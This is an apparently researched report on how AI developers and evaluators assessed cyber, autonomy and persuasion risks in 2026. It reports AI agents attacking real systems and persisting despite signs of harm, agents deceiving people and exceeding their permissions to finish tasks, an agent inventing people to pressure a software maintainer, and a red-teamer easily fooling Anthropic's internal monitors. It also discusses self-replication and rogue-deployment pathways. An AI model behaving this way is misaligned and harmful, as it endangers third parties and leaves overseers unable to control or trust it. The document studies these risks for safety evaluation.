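By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view and was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gives the evidence. The July interpretation had relied on what the models wrote about their situation, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. For the new assessment, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it was shown. When they made it clearer that the systems were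 real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

They also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the events leading up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's conclusion seems to have depended partly on what would let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The second problem Anthropic identified was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Opus 4.7 was a milder case. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

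Both of Anthropic's readings fitted the original transcripts, much as two theories can fit the same failed prediction in Duhem's account. These experiments provided the new evidence needed to choose between the two readings.

AISI's investigators reached a similar view of their own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

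The weakness of such reruns is that they are simulations. In Anthropic's, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30 per cent is. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. That seems wise, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when the people were real, but nobody can yet say how many of these simulated attacks would have happened outside a simulation.

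The evidence best supports the combined reading. Poor containment explains how the agents reached real people in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and misalignment helps explain what they did next. AISI's case is the hardest to attribute to poor security alone, because the institute had intended the agents to have internet access. Some of its prompts were faulty and made the task look unsolvable, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

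Sealing the sandbox makes it safe to go on testing the model as a tool, but it doesn't show what the same model will do for a customer who gives it a hard task and an internet connection. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also suggests that evaluators who strip a model down to measure its capability may be removing some of what restrains its behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

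### Treating the agent as the attacker

One test, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), already used the second threat model. It names the AI agent itself as the threat actor and assumes that the agent is competent and has no malice. The danger is that the agent will take a harmful shortcut to finish its task when the proper route is blocked.

Each scenario gives the agent a job and two simulated tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the other is harmful and comes with an explicit warning about the consequences of using it. The safe tool keeps returning errors, while messages put the agent under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Because the harmful tool supplies the dangerous ability, a model's score depends on its choices and very little on its skill. The benchmark applies six kinds of pressure to 979 scenarios, for a total of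 5,874 tasks across cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biology and chemistry.

Models behaved much worse under pressure. In those tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing harmful tools, at 79 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, apparently because it had been avoiding alarming names more than harmful actions. They also found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to choose harmful tools, so a capability score can't replace a test of conduct.

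PropensityBench came out months before the incidents, and its setup of a blocked task with a harmful way round it also fairly describes ExploitGym's unsolvable tasks. But its agents choose from a list that already includes the harmful option. The agents at OpenAI had to discover the harmful option themselves, which took both the inclination and a great deal of skill. A model could do well on PropensityBench because it recognises a clearly described temptation, and still do harm by a route that nobody had described to it.

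Newer tests more closely resemble the real events. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a faulty capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution. The company admits that it had never run a cyber exercise of that kind that also mixed signs of simulation and reality. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests mostly check whether an agent is too determined to finish its task. They would reveal less about an agent that had its own aims, or one that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

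### Why Anthropic's list has no cyber category

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set capability thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic has thresholds for its four priority risk categories but none for cyberattacks, which fall outside them. It has still run cyber evaluations since February 2025, beginning with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and its released models have filters against cyber misuse.

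The difference follows from the companies' general criteria. OpenAI judged that cyberattacks met all five of its criteria, while Anthropic prefers a short list and gives lower priority to attacks that have done limited damage in the past. As with the hospital attack, they disagree mainly about how much AI will change that pattern.

Both positions were developed largely with human attackers in mind. Anthropic's sabotage category does cover a model that acts on its own, but in that scenario the model tampers with an organisation that has given it wide access. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where agents took control of one of the company's research clusters. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because Hugging Face had given the agents no such access. A cyber threshold would cover an attack on an outsider, but evaluators usually test for it by telling the model whom to attack.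 OpenAI has started to apply its threshold more broadly, and now monitors all tool-using work by its Astra-class models because they may have critical cyber capabilities. This monitoring guards against the models themselves as well as the people using them.

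## Autonomy: how the feared route changed and the tests with it

Evaluators worried about AI models acting without instructions well before the break-ins of summer 2026. They called the subject autonomy, and since 2023 the word has covered at least four threat models.

A bank might have four similar worries about a brilliant new clerk. He could leave with a copy of the client list and set up on his own. He could stay and quietly falsify the accounts. He could run a private business on the bank's computers at night. Or he could do nothing wrong but work so fast that the bank grew beyond what its directors could supervise. The bank would need a different check for each worry, and a clerk who was hopeless at running a business might be very good at falsifying accounts.

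### What each worry requires of a test

In the replication threat model, an AI model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there. It has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produces, which it needs to run), rent or steal servers, earn money and avoid being shut down. Evaluators test for this with tasks such as opening an account or installing a language model on a new machine.

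A model that sabotages its developer from inside needs none of those skills, because the developer already runs it and gives it access. It has to do damage during ordinary work without anyone noticing, so evaluators need to test for stealth. METR's *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026 describes an experiment in which agents worked on an assigned task and a second, unrelated one, while another model watched for signs of the second task.

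In a rogue deployment, AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, for example on the computers of the company that developed them. These agents must stay hidden or survive attempts to remove them, but they don't need to earn money to keep running. Their ability to persist depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model, so evaluators need access to the company.

The worry about research automation is that AI speeds up AI research so much that people can't keep up with the results. Even a perfectly obedient model could cause this, though a model's intentions matter a great deal in the other three threat models. Evaluators can test for research automation by giving the model research and engineering problems, or by checking whether the developer's progress has sped up.

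Companies don't always separate replication from rogue internal deployment. thezvi lists eight pathways in Anthropic's sabotage category, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", which is replication, and "persistent rogue internal deployment". A reader who saw only the category's name might not realise that it covers either.

### The replication tests

The early replication results show what evaluators feared, though they are now outdated as measurements of AI. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how ARC Evals, now METR, built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

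The researchers did not find this very reassuring. They warned that their tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents, and that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents. They also thought that once a system could replicate and adapt, it might become much harder to put limits on what else it could do. One reason to test for replication, then, was that other tests might become less informative once a model could do it.

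In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave early Gemini models similar tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The models mostly failed to finish them alone, so the team split the tasks into milestones and estimated how much human help the models would have needed. This is better than pass/fail scoring, which would give zero to both a model that needs one hint and a model that needs fifty, even though the first is much closer to success.

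That year, METR looked at the later steps of the pathway in an analysis of what it called rogue replication. It asked whether escaped models could earn enough money, for instance through email fraud, to buy computing power, and whether the authorities could shut them down. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such models.

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, divides replication into obtaining the weights, getting onto new computers, staying on them and acquiring resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It still struggled to pass identity checks and set up a lasting deployment. Models have improved a lot since then, so these weaknesses may be gone.

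*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports tests of thirty language models from eight families, each given software tools and access to a computer's command line. The main finding, stated in the title, sounds more alarming than RepliBench's, but the two use "replication" differently. Here it means starting a second copy, which is only one step in the pathway that METR analysed. A model that can copy itself may still be unable to pay for a server.

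### Why developers moved on

By 2026 replication was no longer the central concern. OpenAI lists it in a research category, and Anthropic treats it as one of eight pathways. Both companies have thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research, and Anthropic also prioritizes the risk of sabotage.

The test results don't explain this change. Models were getting better at replication tasks and, in its analysis, METR had not found anything that would reliably stop an escaped model, so a decision based on the results should have moved replication up the list.

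A better explanation is that companies began using AI differently. A model that only answers questions has few opportunities to sabotage anything, so escaping was the obvious way for it to cause harm. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if people stay heavily involved in reviewing a model's work, and highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior engineers with little oversight. So the evidence behind the new interest in sabotage was about models' access, and collecting it didn't require a capability test.

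The case for treating research automation as a threat depends more on belief. Anthropic's "best working guess" is that research automation is the threat most likely to transform the world, though the company says its staff don't agree on a likelihood. The guess is reasonable only to someone who already has a view about how far AI progress can accelerate, and no one could have got that view from a replication test.

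The change of focus has a drawback, because monitoring inside an AI company can catch sabotage or a rogue deployment there but doesn't cover a model that has been stolen or that anyone can download. Such a model could still cause harm by replicating, and tests of research skill would check for that only indirectly.

### Measuring autonomy by task length

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of software and research-engineering tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

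p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, although it may finish them in minutes.

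In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over 28 months, the horizon would grow 16-fold at the slower rate and 128-fold at the faster one.

A 50 per cent success rate is more useful to someone who can keep trying. In research automation, a developer can run four attempts at a task and keep any that work. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. A saboteur whose failures get noticed may have only one attempt. A replicating model that must complete ten such tasks in a row, without retries, would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time. The same horizon could therefore worry someone who fears fast research but reassure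 someone who fears escape.

The scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample.

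Then METR began to run out of tasks that models failed. It needs some of these to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Before its latest update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

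METR published that update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

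### Means, motive and opportunity

A long time horizon shows that a model can do a lot of work unaided, but not whether it would misuse that ability or get away with it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to answer all three questions together for rogue deployments, sorting its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The report covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning.

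In assessing whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A rogue deployment would need these skills to last, so a general software score would have overstated the danger.

The evidence on agents' motives came largely from cases where they cheated. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and it gave little weight to propensity benchmarks. The motive it observed, completing a task, is not the one that would best explain a lasting rogue deployment.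 A task-driven agent might still start such a deployment if it needed more computing power, but it might have no reason to maintain it afterwards.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model and trying to get past the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the best models would find it very hard to evade the monitoring, because they still had to reason in words to do hard tasks. A model that could plan an attack without writing anything down would undermine that conclusion, even if it were no better at anything else.

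Overall, METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The finding applies only to agents running without human knowledge or permission. An agent could also undermine human control indirectly while doing its assigned job, for example by making safety research slightly worse or by nudging managers towards trusting it more. METR's question doesn't cover this case, because such an agent has permission to run. Even frequent searches for unauthorized agents could leave the work of authorized ones unchecked.

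Anthropic's sabotage category is meant to cover much of this. The February report included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but according to thezvi, the August report, which renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", excludes them. An authorised agent that damages safety research through carelessness would therefore fall outside both METR's question and Anthropic's renamed category.

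The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that its need for good relationships with them affected some of its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. However, METR had the right to publish without the companies' approval, which earlier arrangements had not always given it.

### When the tests run out

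In its February 2026 report, Anthropic also had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It used two internal sets of research tasks. The model scored at or near the top of the scale on most of the first set and 0.613 on the second. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the second score had been below 0.6.

A score above that line means only that the test no longer shows that the model can't replace a researcher. When Anthropic couldn't rule out danger from Opus 4 in biology, it added safeguards as a precaution. In this case, it turned to another source of evidence and rated the risk very low.

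That source was a survey of 16 technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that none thought it met the threshold. Staff praised its "raw power" but said it couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work or weigh an organisation's priorities.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's judgement rested primarily on this survey, and that the survey could not support it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent. Five respondents first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. In its original review, METR (2026)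 objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff were told in the survey that it would help decide whether to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such answers in any case, because its own trials had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

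METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. This is good evidence, but much of it became available only after the release, so a company can't use that part to decide whether to release a model. If a model could automate such a field, the reports would come too late to inform that decision.

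Anthropic had exhausted its tests, so it was relying more heavily on its threat model. The staff's answers were reassuring only if full automation was the danger and judgement was the bottleneck. METR disputed the first assumption, arguing that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

The evidence since then supports METR's objection. In November, METR found that public models still failed at designing useful evaluations and that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's internal models may have better judgement than the public ones. But the findings suggest that a low score on judgement tasks is poor evidence that research isn't speeding up, perhaps because a laboratory that can easily run a hundred experiments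 doesn't need an AI that can pick the best one.

Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields, such as energy or weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. By August, Anthropic had consulted some specialists in other fields. thezvi notes that the estimate for robotics, a speed-up of about 10 per cent, came from one person.

### Measuring the company instead of the model

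Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was openly less confident in its assessment because its best tests had saturated.

One response was a harder test, CoBench, which asks models to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent, and Mythos Preview scored 54.8. However, thezvi estimates that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general capability index. Model 2 may have specialised in internal work, in which case the general index would understate its effect on research.

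The other response was to measure the pace of research directly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's current threshold. Progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. This measure avoids saturation, because a rate of progress has no maximum score. It also detects acceleration that happens without full automation, which the staff survey could have missed.

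But a capability test is supposed to give a warning before the harm begins, and this threshold measures something that is already happening. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning of a far more extreme case, in which a year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how quickly a doubling leads to that extreme case, which is part of the threat model.

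The measurement is also much less precise than the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, then arrived at roughly two after its own 11-week investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 with other developers' models included. It also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

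Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both have read much the same numbers, and the range is wide enough that either could be right.

Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of progress. She divides progress into growth in the computing power used for training and improvements in algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a month. If computing power grows no faster, doubling the total from two to four means algorithms must contribute three units, three times as much as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes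 nine times as much labour. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that the speedup would have to be about tenfold.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the total rises from 2 to 2.8, algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast, and the extra labour needed falls from nine times to a little over three times. Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up roughly matches the twelvefold or so that Anthropic's staff informally report. Those reports are weak support, given METR's doubts about how well people judge such speed-ups.

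Outsiders can't do much to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone with a copy of the old replication tasks could run them on a new model and dispute the result, but they would need Anthropic's records to dispute a measurement of its research pace.

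## Persuasion: how definitions decided whether it was tested

Outsiders who can pay volunteers can test how persuasive an AI model is without a company's records. The test can also be fairly realistic, because researchers can have a model argue with people and see whether they change their minds. Yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. Their decisions depended largely on how each company defined the capability and what harm it had in mind.

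### Five threat models

In the first threat model, someone uses AI to shift the opinions of millions of people, perhaps to swing an election. The persuader could be a political campaign, a foreign government or the company that runs the chatbot. A small average shift might be enough, so a test has to measure the average effect, how long it lasts, and how many people would come across the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning, and considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

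An average is nearly useless for judging whether a model could manipulate one person in a high-stakes position, such as an engineer who controls access to a power company's network. The attacker can study the engineer for months, but the engineer has training, colleagues to consult and a job to lose. Evaluators would need to know how often a model can get a wary person to do something with serious personal consequences, and they can't ethically make those consequences real.

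Fraud depends on the few people who are most easily deceived. If a scammer writes to a million people and one in a thousand pays, there are 1,000 victims, even though the average recipient's beliefs have hardly changed. A test of fraud should therefore count the people who hand over money. It should also measure how much work the model saves the scammer.

A model might also persuade its own overseers, for example by convincing staff that a safety alarm was false. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent tried something similar with an outsider when it invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. To assess the threat to overseers, evaluators need to measure propensity as well as ability, and their volunteers should resemble real overseers, who know that the system may mislead them and can check its logs.

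The last threat model is long-term influence through companionship. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year may come to rely on it emotionally and take its advice because they trust it, regardless of its arguments. A company could produce this reliance by accident if it trains a model to keep people coming back. A test would have to measure whether people follow bad advice from a chatbot they are attached to, and whether they withdraw from friends who might contradict it. This would take months, and the company would probably have replaced the model before the results were in.

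A model could be dangerous in one of these ways and harmless in another. For example, a model that debates well might be a poor companion, or vice versa.

### How OpenAI defined persuasion and then dropped it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. It compared models with human persuaders, on the reasoning that strong persuasion is rare and takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. The levels were:

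- Low: as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI called its levels speculative, but it could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards. The scale also combined several threat models. OpenAI justified the Medium level partly by citing scams, the High level by citing elections, and the Critical level by citing the extraction of secrets and the control of nation states. It put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) in the same category.

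Early tests covered only parts of this. OpenAI compared its models' arguments with replies that people had posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. By late 2024 its o1 model beat a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and OpenAI rated the model Medium. That comparison is relevant to a threat model of mass-produced political arguments. Phuong and colleagues' 2024 tests of early Gemini models were closer to the fraud threat model. In some, the model chatted with volunteers and tried to get them to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities.

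In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and gave several reasons. Its rules already banned using its products to manipulate political views, and its staff investigated influence operations. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards that let people see where content came from. It also concluded that persuasion did not fit the framework's new criteria, but did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet.

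The sentence giving this last reason stresses severe harm, but the severity requirement had barely changed. In 2023 a catastrophic risk was one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and in 2025 "many individuals" became thousands of people. The purpose of the categories changed more. OpenAI had described the 2023 categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Persuasion could qualify as a tripwire because it is a step in many pathways to catastrophe, even if it never causes one alone. The 2025 criteria require a causal pathway from the capability itself to severe harm, which is much harder to show for a capability that mostly helps other attacks succeed.

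Parts of the old persuasion category remain under other names. The research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering where an attack requires it, and the category for undermining safeguards includes deception. Persuasion itself did not become a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

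That is still the Preparedness Framework's position. The separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements does include harmful manipulation, which it defines as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so the threat model is again mass political influence.

### What Google DeepMind added

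Google DeepMind introduced its threshold in September 2025. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can use interactions with people to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specific high-stakes settings. This must also lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind still labels the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how large a "substantial" change is.

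This definition differs in scope from OpenAI's 2023 definition. It requires a model to change what people do as well as what they think, and to do so while interacting with them. A model that only wrote propaganda for others to post might therefore not count, whereas OpenAI's category explicitly included static content. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, which excludes a model that persuades its overseers in pursuit of its own goals. A separate threshold for stealth may cover some of those cases, since it concerns a model's ability to get around basic oversight. Emotional reliance on an AI companion would count only if somebody exploited it.

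*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the company's tests and distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The researchers ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants dealt with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, some with a model without such instructions, and some with no AI. In the finance studies, participants made simulated investments, and in the health studies they chose between dietary supplements.

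The researchers measured how often the model succeeded and how often it tried manipulative tactics. The model tried these tactics most often when told to, and was least effective on health. Success in one domain did not predict success in another. If that holds more generally, no single persuasion score can stand in for all five threat models, and evaluators would have to test each setting they care about. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies, where investments were simulated, does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

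Google now uses these methods to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

### AI against professional persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI is dangerously persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Many had time to research the issues in advance, and the best could win £1,000.

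The AI was more persuasive than all of them. In the first two experiments, it moved people's attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation. The elite debaters' effect was 6 points smaller than the AI's in the first experiment. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but their effect was still about 4 points smaller. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

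The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the coached debaters matched its persuasiveness. That restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

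False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. This is a problem for a definition that separates informing people from tricking them, because plausible errors may exploit no particular weakness and still leave people misinformed.

The last experiment measured behaviour, in the form of donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

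This comes closer to fraud than a change of opinion does, since people gave away money. But the charity was real, the sum was small, and the participants had only just received it. A scammer has to get past a bank's checks and a victim's doubts about the scammer's identity. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scamming people and swaying human auditors as possible uses of persuasive AI but tested neither.

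Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. A fraudster needs persuasion to last only until the money arrives, but a campaign that starts a year before an election would have to persuade the same voters repeatedly.

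Other studies also found that models are persuasive once a conversation begins. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure". In such studies, researchers make sure that participants receive the message, which a campaign or a company can't do.

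### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial product, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the subject.

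The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, these effects would be equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points away from the campaign's position to 3.7 points toward it.

The difference arose partly because people rarely discussed topics where the chatbot could bring up the message. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw it. They had chosen basic income partly because it would come up easily. By comparison, questions about abortion made up only 0.04 per cent of conversations.

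The other reason is that the message had little effect on the people who received it. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on those who received it, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between the two methods, and the weakness of the message accounts for a factor of about five. A passing mention of basic income was about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat.

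The models themselves could persuade. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had similar instructions to take a favourable view of social media, and it shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on topics more polarised than basic income. They also acknowledge that a determined company could train its model to be more persuasive, which they did not try. But pushing harder would be easier to notice, since even this restrained campaign made users somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

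### One question with several answers

These experiments are consistent with each other, because an AI can be very persuasive once a conversation begins and still persuade few people if hardly anyone agrees to talk to it. Whether AI is dangerously persuasive can't be answered without specifying who is trying to persuade whom, and how they would get the conversation started.

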